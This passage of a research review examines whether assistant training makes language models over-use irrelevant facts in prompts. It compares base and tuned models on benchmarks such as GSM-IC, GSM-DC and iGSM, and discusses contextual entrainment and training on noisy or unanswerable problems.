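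Su and colleagues think that larger models read too much into a document's structure and mistake notes for requests. They compared how surprising each model found correct responses and responses that wrongly acted on the notes. The wrong responses were 2.24 times as surprising as the correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times as surprising for a model with 32 billion parameters. However, the largest Qwen3 model wrote the wrong responses, and bigger models in the same family may write more like it, which could explain part of the trend.

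These failures resemble the relevance assumption because the model acts on something only because it is in the prompt. But they involve instructions rather than facts, like the preferences in BenchPreS. As with the kiwis, it may also be unclear whether the model should ignore the remarks. The prompt used to generate them asked for remarks that people would "subconsciously want to follow", and a human assistant who found an editor's note in a draft might reasonably act on it.

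### How far this applies to the newest models

GPT-5.5 is the newest model given any of these tests, but its results cover only disturbance. The most recent results on over-use of facts in word problems are for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from the GSM-NoOp rerun. Lampinen's memory study included the later Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, but it was about a different mistake.

Over-use may not have faded as models have improved. Step-by-step reasoning reduced disturbance in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and a model that makes fewer slips overall will make fewer in a long prompt. But over-use depends on what the model takes the user to mean, and a more capable model can think of more reasons why a detail might matter. The Qwen3 results are consistent with this, although they come from one model family and concern instructions. The GSM-NoOp rerun is more encouraging about plainly irrelevant facts,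 but it doesn't show how newer models handle the many details whose relevance is uncertain.

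## Models compared before and after instruction tuning

Tests of released assistants show that models sometimes use facts they should ignore, but not what causes this. One way to find out is to give the same prompts to a base model and the assistant its developer made from it. If assistant training causes the relevance assumption, the base model should use unneeded facts less often. Most of the evidence suggests the opposite, although few of the tests measure this directly. The tuned models have often had preference training as well as instruction tuning, so the comparison usually measures the effect of assistant training as a whole.

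### What can distort the comparison

Prompt format is the most basic problem in comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, because a base model doesn't reliably respond to a question with an answer. Adding a sentence at the start can change what kind of text the prompt resembles, so accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the sentence's relevance. Researchers often include worked examples to address this, but an example also shows the model whether a solution uses every number. The two versions usually differ in ability too, and if a model barely solves the original problems, an added sentence can more easily turn its correct answers into wrong ones.

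*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the set-up affects such comparisons. The study compared base and tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of problems and the tuned version about 58%. Adding eight worked examples raised the tuned model's score by 33 points, to 91.5%, and the base model's by fewer than five, to 95.4%.

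Even the 33-point gap without examples may overstate the harm from tuning, because the two versions made their attempts differently. Each of the base model's attempts began with a different likely first word, while the tuned model's attempts were ordinary random samples. More varied attempts are an advantage when only one has to succeed.

Munjal and colleagues also tested models on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of altered competition problems. The alterations are meant to make a familiar solution method fail, and none that they describe adds an unneeded fact. The tuned version of Kimi-K2, the largest model, scored 94.2% on the ordinary problems and 76.3% on the altered ones. The drop is evidence that the model relies on familiar methods, not that it makes the relevance assumption.

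Their test of clinical calculations, MedCalc, may come closer, because clinical cases tend to include details that the calculation doesn't need. Without worked examples, the base version did better in six of the eight pairs. The data-composition hypothesis predicts this result, but the scores don't separate mistakes about relevance from other mistakes, and the difference in sampling applies here too.

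### GSM-IC tested a base model

The best-known early evidence of distraction came from a base model. For their 2023 benchmark, GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues took 100 GSM8K problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In a problem about fairground tickets, the sentence might be about a neighbor who rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. They varied the topic, names and numbers to produce 58,052 problems and used 4,000 of them.

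Their main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) lists it as the base of the GPT-3.5 series. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) classes it as a standard language model, unlike ChatGPT, which is instruction-tuned. So code-davinci-002 had not been instruction-tuned, and assistant training can't have caused its errors.

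Shi and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003, a descendant of code-davinci-002 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with two kinds of prompt. "Every version" is the share of the 100 original problems that the model solved no matter which sentence the researchers added.

| Prompt | Problems | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
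|---|---|---|---|
| Work step by step | Original | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| | With an irrelevant sentence | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| | Every version | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Break into sub-questions | Original | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| | With an irrelevant sentence | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| | Every version | 18.0 | 5.0 |

The base model lost 22.6 and 16.5 points, and the tuned model lost 11.6 and 4.7. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the comparison probably favors the tuned model. The researchers chose problems that at least one prompting method had solved, and they used the base model, code-davinci-002, for most of their work. If they also used it to choose the problems, some of its 95% score was luck, and its score would have fallen somewhat after any change to the problems. The "every version" scores are also mixed. On questions about football reports, where most of the passage is naturally irrelevant,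 the two models were within about three points of each other.

The base model's mistakes included both over-use and disturbance. In one problem, Maria buys an 8-dollar bar of soap every two months, so she spends 48 dollars a year on soap. An irrelevant sentence adds that her neighbor buys shampoo every 10 months. With the sub-question prompt, the model used the neighbor's 10 months and answered 960. With the step-by-step prompt, it left out the 10 but still answered incorrectly, giving 96.

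### Worked examples with an unneeded fact

Most of the GSM-IC prompts contained one solved problem, about Elsa's and Anna's apples, in which every number mattered, as in a very small set of clean training data. Shi and colleagues added the irrelevant sentence "Liz has 4 peaches" to this example and left its solution unchanged. Accuracy with code-davinci-002 rose from 72.4% to 76.8% with the step-by-step prompt, from 77.5% to 80.7% with sub-questions, and from 54.4% to 62.2% when the model wrote a short program.

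The model became better at ignoring irrelevant facts after a single example of how to do so, which supports the general idea behind the data-composition hypothesis. But the new example recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost with the step-by-step prompt. Adding a sentence to the original prompt that told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information worked about as well, raising accuracy to 77.8%.

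The clean example can't have been the main cause of the errors either. Without any example, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% on the original problems to 29.0% on problems with an irrelevant sentence added. It lost a third of its accuracy, compared with a quarter when it had the clean example.

More clean examples did have a slight effect in the predicted direction. Using four instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3% and also helped on the shorter GSM-IC problems, but it lowered accuracy on the longer GSM-IC problems from 70.8% to 69.4%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the examples, though a drop of 1.4 points is weak evidence for that.

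### A true fact about something else

The most direct recent comparison, Liu and Chu's *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), uses simpler questions, such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" They placed true statements about something else, such as "Paris is part of France," or false statements about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France," before the questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

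| Model | Version | Question alone | After the true statement | After the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| | tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| | tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| | tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The Llama pair is the most informative because both versions did equally well on the question alone. Adding the true but unneeded statement lowered the base version's score by 35 points and the tuned version's by 6, and a difference in overall ability can't explain that gap.

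Format might explain some of the drop. The true statement hurt Gemma's base version far more than the false one did, which is strange if the model was only wrongly treating the statement as evidence about Tokyo. It may have stopped answering the question and produced some other kind of text. The size of the drop also depends on the sample. On the pairs of statements and questions used for another experiment in the study, Llama's base version lost 20 points and its tuned version lost 5, a smaller gap but still a large one.

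The effect of tuning varied more when Liu and Chu tested opinions instead of facts. They put an opinion on one subject before a question about another and checked whether the model took the same side as it did without that opinion. On average, tuning made Llama and Mistral more consistent but made Gemma less consistent.

Each of these questions asked for a fact that the model either knew or didn't, and none required a calculation. The kiwi problem is different because a model could mistakenly use the number of small kiwis in its calculation. A better test of the hypothesis would give GSM-NoOp problems to base and tuned versions of the same model, with identical worked examples, and count how often each version used the number from the added clause.

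### Words that become likelier once mentioned

The main rival explanation starts with pretraining. Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a language model to give a word a higher probability after it has appeared in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, credit the idea to Niu and colleagues, who described it in 2025. The measure is the change in a word's score when some text $c$ comes before the question $q$:

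$$\Delta_{\text{word}} = \text{score}(\text{word} \mid c, q) - \text{score}(\text{word} \mid q)$$

Raising a word's score by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any word with an unchanged score by about 2.7. The effect is consistent with how base models learn, since a word that has just appeared in ordinary text is likely to appear again.

Kukreja and colleagues measured entrainment in two families of base models, first in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and then in Pythia. They fitted the results with $E(N) = aN^b$, where $E$ is the increase in the mentioned word's score and $N$ is the number of parameters. A positive $b$ means larger models are more affected. The table shows the Cerebras-GPT results for four kinds of added text. The exponents come from factual questions about many relations, and the question about Germany's capital is only an example. The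 last column, calculated from $b$, compares $E$ for a model with $E$ for one a tenth of its size.

| Kind of text before the question | Example | Mentioned word in the example | $b$ | Effect in a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | −0.33 | × 0.47 |
| Related true statement | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | −0.14 | × 0.73 |
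| Irrelevant true statement | "The water is warm." | warm | +0.09 | × 1.23 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | Calculator | +0.22 | × 1.65 |

The increase caused by a false statement fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the increase caused by a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia's exponents had the same signs. Kukreja and colleagues think that larger models copy more readily but also filter better, and that filtering works only on text whose meaning is relevant to the question.

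The effect of random words grows, but "Calculator" starts so far behind "Berlin" that doubling its odds, or multiplying them by seven, is unlikely to change the answer. A word mentioned in a related statement is more likely to displace the right answer. In the smallest model, a related statement raised the score of the word it mentioned by 7.06 and the score of the right answer by only 1.35. In the largest, the increases were 3.90 and 3.34, so the wrong word gained only 0.56 on the right one.

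Adding a true parallel fact to a prompt can still greatly weaken a more recent model's preference for the right answer. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", covering 19 kinds of relation. In 75.5% of the tests, the model favored the right answer without the first sentence, and adding that sentence reduced the right answer's lead by at least half a point. The average loss in those cases was 3.86 points, enough to cut the odds of "Beijing" over "Tokyo" to about a fiftieth of what they were.

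Zheng and Shi then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Switching off 80 heads, chosen using a mixture of all the relations, more than reversed the average loss. Switching off heads chosen for one relation also helped with others, though most with similar ones. So the model seems to have a fairly general mechanism for reusing earlier words.

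### Does entrainment survive tuning?

Liu and Chu found that assistant training did not remove entrainment, so it remains a possible explanation for assistants' errors. They measured how much more likely each model became to repeat the whole added sentence, averaging the change in log-probability over the sentence's tokens. The average increase was 2.42 before tuning and 2.32 after for Gemma, 2.11 and 2.14 for Llama, and 1.67 and 1.48 for Mistral. An increase of about 2 makes each token roughly seven times as probable.

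The tuned models therefore had almost as strong a tendency as the untuned ones to repeat material from the added sentence, but it reduced their accuracy much less. Perhaps tuning had trained them to answer the question despite this tendency, or had made a proper answer likely enough that the tendency mattered less. In either case, tuning did not create the tendency to repeat what is in the prompt.

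Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found a larger effect of instruction tuning in a test with repeated words. Their 15 models, from five families, classified nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other items in between. Ren and Wang measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. In the base models, this gap had grown by 5.04 to 6.89 by the fourth appearance, which multiplied the odds of the right answer by at least 150. The number of items in between did not affect the growth.

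The benefit of repetition was smaller in the tuned models and usually faded as the gap between repetitions grew. In two of them, Mistral and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, repetition made the right answer less likely. Across the four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the benefit shrank steadily with size in the tuned models but stayed about the same in the base models. On a second task, filling a gap in a sentence, the base and tuned models differed in a similar way, but repetition didn't make the right answer less likely in any of the tuned models.

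The earlier text was useful in this experiment because it included the previous answer for the same noun. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the benefit, so most of it had come from reusing those answers. With this change, seven of the eight tuned models did worse on a repeated noun than on a new one. The results suggest that tuned models reuse earlier text less automatically, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training teaches them to use everything. But a repeated noun isn't an unneeded fact, and a model that fails to benefit from its own earlier answer isn't necessarily better at judging relevance.

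Entrainment also can't easily explain the whole kiwi error, because Qu and Gomes found that the same number harmed performance far less in a harmless clause than in a misleading one. But entrainment isn't entirely separate from meaning, since Niu and colleagues found that it was stronger when the text was related to the question.

### When tuning makes models use more

One comparison, *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025), does find that tuned models rely more on what they are given. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that each model could answer unaided and added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer, such as Virginia instead of Delaware as the first US state. They put the paragraph in either a user message or an assistant message and counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer. The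 table shows the percentages for Natural Questions, one of the three question sets.

| Model | From the user: base | From the user: tuned | From the assistant: base | From the assistant: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3 | 77.3 | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7 | 92.4 | 65.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.6 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6 | 84.3 | 62.4 | 82.9 |

In all 12 comparisons across the three sets, the tuned version accepted the user's false claim more often, by 11 to 40 points. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's trust from the assistant to the user. That describes Llama 3 well, but the other three tuned models in this table also became more willing to accept claims from the assistant. Tuning seems to have made them rely more on supplied text in general.

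This increase may not support the hypothesis, because tuning also makes models better at following instructions, and that alone could produce it. The instructions in the prompt were to choose the correct answer based on the document, so a model that picked Virginia was arguably doing as it was told. When the researchers told the models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's rate on the same question set fell by 69%, although the open models hardly changed. Base models also have no built-in format for conversations, so Han and colleagues had to invent markers for the two speakers.

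Liu and Chu's results suggest that the instruction matters a lot. They too tested Llama 3.1 8B with false statements, but they presented each one as a bare sentence with no request to rely on it, and the tuned version resisted better than the base version. Tuning can therefore make the same model rely more or less on its prompt, depending on how the test presents the information. A false paragraph about which state came first is also still relevant to the question, so a model that accepts it has failed to doubt a claim. This is a different error from using the number of small kiwis, which is true but should be ignored.

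### When tuning makes models use less

Assistant training can also make models worse at using information they do need. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a park inside a long irrelevant text, then asked eight open models from five families to retrieve it. Most base versions found it almost every time, and most tuned versions did worse. In the worst case, the score fell from 100% to 84.7%.

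The tuned models could still find the sentence. When Wang and colleagues removed the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, the worst-affected model recovered to 99.3%. With the markers in place, an attention head that normally retrieves information from the prompt attended less to the user's text. In two Llama 2 models, artificially increasing that attention recovered part of the loss but slightly lowered scores on questions that also required arithmetic.

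Wang and colleagues also blame the composition of the training data, but for the opposite effect to the one in the data-composition hypothesis. If a model already knows the answer to a training prompt, it can produce the right response without using anything the user supplied. Training on many such prompts could teach it to rely on its own knowledge. To see how common they were, the researchers measured attention from the response to the user's text. At their main cut-off, only 10% of the prompts in ShareGPT, a collection of chats, depended on that text, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and WizardLM's share ranges from 34% to 6% depending on where it is set.

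If Wang and colleagues are right, training on many prompts that a model can answer from memory will weaken its use of supplied information. This complicates the hypothesis, because it means that even requests with hardly any facts, such as one for a poem about autumn, can affect whether the model assumes every detail is relevant. Exercises that include only the necessary facts push the model toward using every fact, but these requests push it toward using fewer, so the scarcity of unneeded facts alone can't determine the result.

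The researchers tested their explanation by training models with a marker on prompts whose answers depended on the user's text, then including the marker in every test. Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT recovered 70.1% of the hidden sentence's key words, up from 33.8%. Its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, though some other models' ratings improved.

The ordinary training runs fit the explanation less well. Without the marker, Llama 2 7B recovered 98.5% after training on UltraChat but only 73.8% after training on WizardLM, even though WizardLM had a larger share of context-dependent prompts and the model trained on it took an easier test with shorter texts. Something besides the share of context-dependent prompts must matter, perhaps how closely the training prompts resemble the test.

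Later comparisons have not shown a simple trend. Ren and Wang's finding that repetition helps tuned models less at a distance is consistent with the loss in long texts. Han and colleagues found that tuned models relied more on user text, but the text was a short paragraph that the prompt told the model to use. A tuned model might therefore overlook a sentence buried in a long document and still give too much weight to one placed beside the question. That would fit the idea that tuning teaches models to assume every detail matters, but only in short requests. The same training would then have to teach this assumption while making the model less attentive to the rest of what users supply.

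## Experiments that add unneeded or missing facts to training

Assistant training changes many things at once, so comparing a base model with an assistant can't isolate the effect of unneeded facts in training data. A direct test would train copies of one model on two sets of prompts that differ only in whether they contain such facts. If the data-composition hypothesis is right, the copy trained on prompts without them should use unneeded facts more often when tested. The test should also measure the model before this training. Otherwise, a gap between the copies could mean either that the prompts without unneeded facts taught the model to use them, or that the model already did so and the other prompts taught it to stop. No published experiment seems to meet all of these conditions, but several meet some.

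### One model, five training sets

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its program, GSM-DC, generates arithmetic problems from a network of linked quantities. One problem says that the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets and that Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, then asks how many Zion Markets Science Park has. The program can add statements about other shops without changing the answer, which is 4. In the most distracting version, 14 of the 16 statements are irrelevant.

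Released models did badly on these problems. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 26% with one irrelevant quantity to 2% with 15. The drop could have many causes, and the researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4.1's training data, so they trained a model themselves.

Every training run started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta, and used 30,000 problems with worked solutions. The training sets differed in how many unneeded quantities the problems contained, but the solutions always computed only the needed ones. The table shows the percentage of the model's solutions that used the right quantities and got every calculation right. The training problems took up to 15 steps, and the longer test problems took 16 to 22.

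| Unneeded facts in training | Clean test | Test with unneeded facts | Drop in points | Longer problems, clean | Longer problems with unneeded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 46 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Some | 69.4 | 65.8 | 4 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 4 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| A mixture of amounts | 78.1 | 73.2 | 5 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

The copy trained on clean problems and the copy trained on many unneeded facts scored equally well on the clean test, so general ability can't explain why one lost 46 points and the other only 4. This is the best evidence that what is in the training data can determine whether a model ignores unneeded facts.

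Most of the errors were also the kind to expect if training had taught the model that every detail matters. On the test with unneeded facts, 58.7% of the clean-trained copy's solutions used the wrong quantities, either including an irrelevant one or missing a needed one. On the clean test, that share was at most 18%, because only 18% of the solutions failed for any reason. The unneeded facts also disrupted some of the calculations. When the clean-trained copy chose the right quantities, it still made a calculation error 13% of the time, compared with 2% for the copy trained on a mixture.

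Adding unneeded facts also made the prompts longer, and length is the main other difference between them. The clean version of the supermarket problem has two statements, and the most distracting version has 16. Clean training included some long prompts, for problems that took up to 15 steps, but those always had long solutions. The clean-trained copy may therefore have learned to match the length of its solution to the length of the prompt, which would look much like assuming that every fact is relevant. Irrelevant padding without any quantities would be a better control than equally long prompts in which every fact mattered, which could not separate the two explanations because they would teach the same link between length and steps.

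The experiment also lacks a comparable score for Llama before the training. Llama was already an assistant, so training on the clean set may only have preserved a habit that the other sets removed.

Two further results suggest that the habit was strong and that it depended on the training method as well as the data. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to judge individual steps, including whether they were irrelevant, and used it to choose among steps that the model proposed. This raised the clean-trained copy's score on problems of up to 15 steps by only half a point, perhaps because the model seldom proposed the right step. When all the training problems were clean, updating every weight in the model made it considerably more robust than using LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

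### How much exposure a model needs

The copies trained with few or some unneeded facts both scored 13 to 15 points below the clean-trained copy on the clean test. They also did worse on the longer problems, whether or not those problems contained unneeded facts. If exposure to unneeded facts simply taught a model to better select the facts it needs, a small amount shouldn't lower its scores.

The unneeded facts can't easily explain the loss, because the set with few of them is not very different from the clean set. It has none in problems of 11 or more steps, and at most one in problems of three to ten steps. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible. Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs, which would have shown how much the scores vary by chance. This unexplained 15-point shift is a reason for caution about all the figures in the table, although it is much smaller than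 the 46-point drop.

The small dose removed most of the sensitivity to unneeded facts. The copy trained on it lost only 3 points when the test included such facts, and it scored 60.6% on the problems that had the most of them.

Real exercises are not perfectly clean. Wu found an unneeded condition in about 6% of GSM8K problems. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, reports an average of 0.21 unneeded quantities per training problem before the researchers changed anything. Collections like these resemble the set with few unneeded facts more than the clean one. GSM-DC therefore supports the claim that perfectly clean data can produce the habit, but also suggests that ordinary exercises might contain enough irrelevant material to prevent it.

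That second inference is less secure. The model went through its 30,000 problems 50 times, so it saw even rare kinds of problem often. The irrelevant statements in the test also had the same form as those in training. The irrelevant details an assistant encounters vary more, and learning to ignore last year's price in an exercise may not help it much to ignore a holiday mentioned in a description of a rash. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anantheswaran and colleagues that added irrelevant variables to mathematics problems less uniformly. Fine-tuning on those problems made models only partly robust.

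### A model trained on nothing else

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on generated problems called iGSM, so earlier training on web text or chats could not influence the results. GSM-DC later borrowed iGSM's vocabulary and sentence templates. Each problem describes how a set of quantities depend on one another, and the model must find one of them. In a simple example from the paper, two of the six statements are irrelevant to the answer. As in GSM-DC, the training solutions compute only the quantities needed for the answer.

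The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind. Its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary calculations (an average of 0.00 to two decimal places), even on problems that needed more steps than any in training. It was therefore not solving them by computing every quantity until it reached the right one.

The exception came when the researchers kept a problem but asked a new, randomly chosen question about it, which changed which quantities mattered. Correct solutions to the longest problems then contained an average of 0.66 unnecessary operations. The model had probably learned a pattern in how the generator chose questions and relied on it a little too much.

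Ye and colleagues also examined what the model had worked out before it wrote anything. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal state whether it treated a given quantity as needed. With the original questions, the probe was right at least 94% of the time. When the model went on to compute an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually marked that quantity as needed, including in roughly four out of five cases on the harder problems with the question at the end. These mistakes were therefore planning errors, like the ones that Qu and Gomes traced in the kiwi-style problems.

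The model also tracked how the unneeded quantities depended on each other, although no training solution required this. A model can therefore process a fact quite thoroughly and still leave it out of its answer.

Training on problems with unneeded facts was not enough by itself to teach a model to select the needed ones well. The researchers trained models of different depths and widths on the same problems. On problems that take 28 steps to solve, a narrow model with 20 layers got 97.0% right, while a larger, wide model with four layers got 46.3%. Probes of individual layers suggested that depth mattered because a model needs more layers to identify a needed quantity that is many steps removed from the question.

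The iGSM experiment did not include a second model trained on problems with no unused quantities. It therefore shows that a model can learn to select facts when trained on suitable data, but not that it would have failed to learn this from clean data. GSM-DC does include a comparison with clean data, although its model had already gone through pretraining and assistant training. Repeating the iGSM experiment with clean problems would take fairly little compute and would show whether such problems can teach a model with no earlier training to treat every detail as relevant.

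### Shakespeare in front of the problem

Both of those studies used an artificial language of supermarkets and schools. Rodionov and colleagues used real assistant data, Olmo 3's Dolci collection, but studied a different effect, in which models reason for less time when irrelevant text precedes a problem. In one experiment, they cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

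The researchers suspected that the training data caused this. Olmo 3 already showed the effect after its supervised training in reasoning, so they trained that version further on a small share of the same data, mostly with Shakespeare or unrelated conversation added before the original prompts. The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Text before the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reasoning tokens before | Reasoning tokens after |
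|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 96.1 | 2,671 | 2,869 |
| 16,000 tokens of unrelated chat | 92.2 | 94.5 | 1,781 | 2,674 |
| 32,000 tokens of unrelated chat | 89.1 | 89.8 | 1,611 | 2,606 |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4 | 93.8 | 1,908 | 2,806 |

Before the extra training, irrelevant text shortened the reasoning by 29% to 40%. Afterward, the reduction was only 2% to 9%, even when the text was twice as long as any the researchers had added in training. But irrelevant text reduced accuracy about as much as before. With 32,000 tokens of chat, accuracy fell by 5.4 points before the training and 6.3 points after it. On 500 problems, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

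No comparison model was trained on the same examples without the added text, so some of the change may come from the additional training. That could also explain why accuracy rose slightly when the test had no added text. More training on clean prompts seems less likely to explain why long reasoning returned specifically after Shakespeare text, because the original training on such prompts hadn't had that effect.

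The experiment is good evidence for a hypothesis related to the data-composition hypothesis, namely that a model that learns to check its work only on clean prompts may check less carefully on cluttered ones. It is weak evidence about the relevance assumption, because the added text was deliberately useless. The researchers read through reasoning by Qwen3-32B and found only brief remarks dismissing the play as irrelevant. The model did worse even though it recognized the text as unneeded, so the problem was disturbance rather than over-use. A closer test of the hypothesis would add one plausible but irrelevant sentence to each Dolci prompt, in the place where a detail like last year's price would appear.

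### When training on noisy prompts makes a model worse

Lee and colleagues used a broader training set, NoisyInstruct, which covers mathematics, code, science, conversation and safety. Some of its prompts contain only a question, while others add a distractor, a helpful hint, or both. The researchers trained three open models on it in three ways and then tested them on NoisyBench.

In the supervised version, the model learned to reproduce an answer together with the useful reference information. In the second version, reinforcement learning rewarded a correct final answer in the right format. The third version also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked section of its reasoning. The table shows the study's harmonic mean scores for Qwen3-4B.

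| Added text in the test | Before training | Supervised training | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and for finding useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| Random chat | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Look-alike | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |

With random documents, supervised training lowered the score by 40.6%, rewarding only the answer raised it by 6.8%, and rewarding both the answer and the useful information raised it by 55.4%. The last figure appears to be a mistake, because the 11 test scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.6, not 55.5, which makes the improvement about 25%. Most of the advantage over rewarding only the answer also comes from one logical reasoning test, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. With random chats and look-alikes, the reward for useful information added less than 2 points.

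After supervised training on prompts full of distractors, the model became worse at handling them. This seems to count against the hypothesis, but Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns from new data. The breadth of the losses fits this explanation, since a failure to ignore documents wouldn't obviously lower so many different scores at once. Qwen3-4B's score fell on all 11 tests with random documents, including competition mathematics (from 18.7 to 11.3) and social bias (from 91.0 to 65.0).

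Testing the supervised model without distractors would settle whether it had forgotten how to do mathematics, because a model that had forgotten would do badly there too. The researchers report such tests only for the models that received the extra reward, which improved, so forgetting remains a plausible guess for the supervised ones. Another possible cause is the form of the responses. Qwen3-4B normally reasons at length before it answers, and training it to produce an answer and a reference may have taught it to reason less.

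Forgetting also doesn't explain the results for all three models, since the same data broadly harmed one model but helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B a fair amount. The study reports that supervised training lowered the harmonic mean of the DeepSeek model's scores with random documents by 23.3%, but this was mainly because one tool-use score fell from 1.7 to 1.1. The ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3, and the score on graduate-level science more than doubled.

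These results can't test the data-composition hypothesis, because no model trained on the same questions with the distractors removed. Reinforcement learning on clean prompts might have raised Qwen3-4B's scores just as much. Its mathematics score rose by half, which may have little to do with ignoring documents. The starting point is also uncertain, because the study's appendix identifies the model as Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which averaged 45.2 with random documents in the main benchmark, not 35.7.

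The comparison between the two rewards is better controlled because both used the same prompts. When a program or a judge checks only the final answer, a model can earn the reward without distinguishing useful information from useless information. Rewarding the model directly for making that distinction seems to help, though by much less than the headline figure. It also requires someone to know in advance which information is useful, which nobody knows for most real prompts.

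### Problems that have no answer

Exercises rarely contain unneeded facts, and they can nearly always be solved. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested what a model learns from the second pattern, in an experiment that is better controlled than most of those on unneeded facts.

The researchers trained four open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In the standard training set, every problem was solvable. In the others, the researchers replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, for example by deleting a key number. Deleting a number hardly changes the length of a prompt. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" in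 reply to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

This study also tested the models before training. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after training on solvable problems alone. The other three models refused 0% or 1% of the time after that training. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the time, compared with 1% when all of them were solvable.

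A short calculation explains why the mix matters so much. Suppose a model judges that a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$, and that it would solve the problem with probability $q$ if a solution exists. Answering earns $(1-u)q$ on average, while refusing earns $u$. Refusing is therefore the better choice only if

$$\frac{u}{1-u} > q$$

If every training problem is solvable, $u$ is always 0 and the model never gains by refusing, however odd the problem looks. If 10% are unanswerable, the odds that a problem is unanswerable are 1 to 9 before the model sees any clue. A model that solves half of the solvable problems should refuse when it sees a clue at least 4.5 times as common in unanswerable problems as in solvable ones. If 1% are unanswerable, the clue has to be about 50 times as common. If 50% are unanswerable, the model does better by refusing even without a clue.

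The results follow this pattern fairly well. Replacing 1% of the problems made little difference. Replacing half of them produced refusal rates of about 95% in Qwen2.5-7B but lowered its average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%. At 10%, most accuracy losses were 5 points or less, though two models lost 8 and 10 points on a set of only 40 competition problems. Some of the loss may come from errors in the data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's supposedly unanswerable problems and found that about 13% did not qualify. Training rewarded models for refusing any of these that were solvable.

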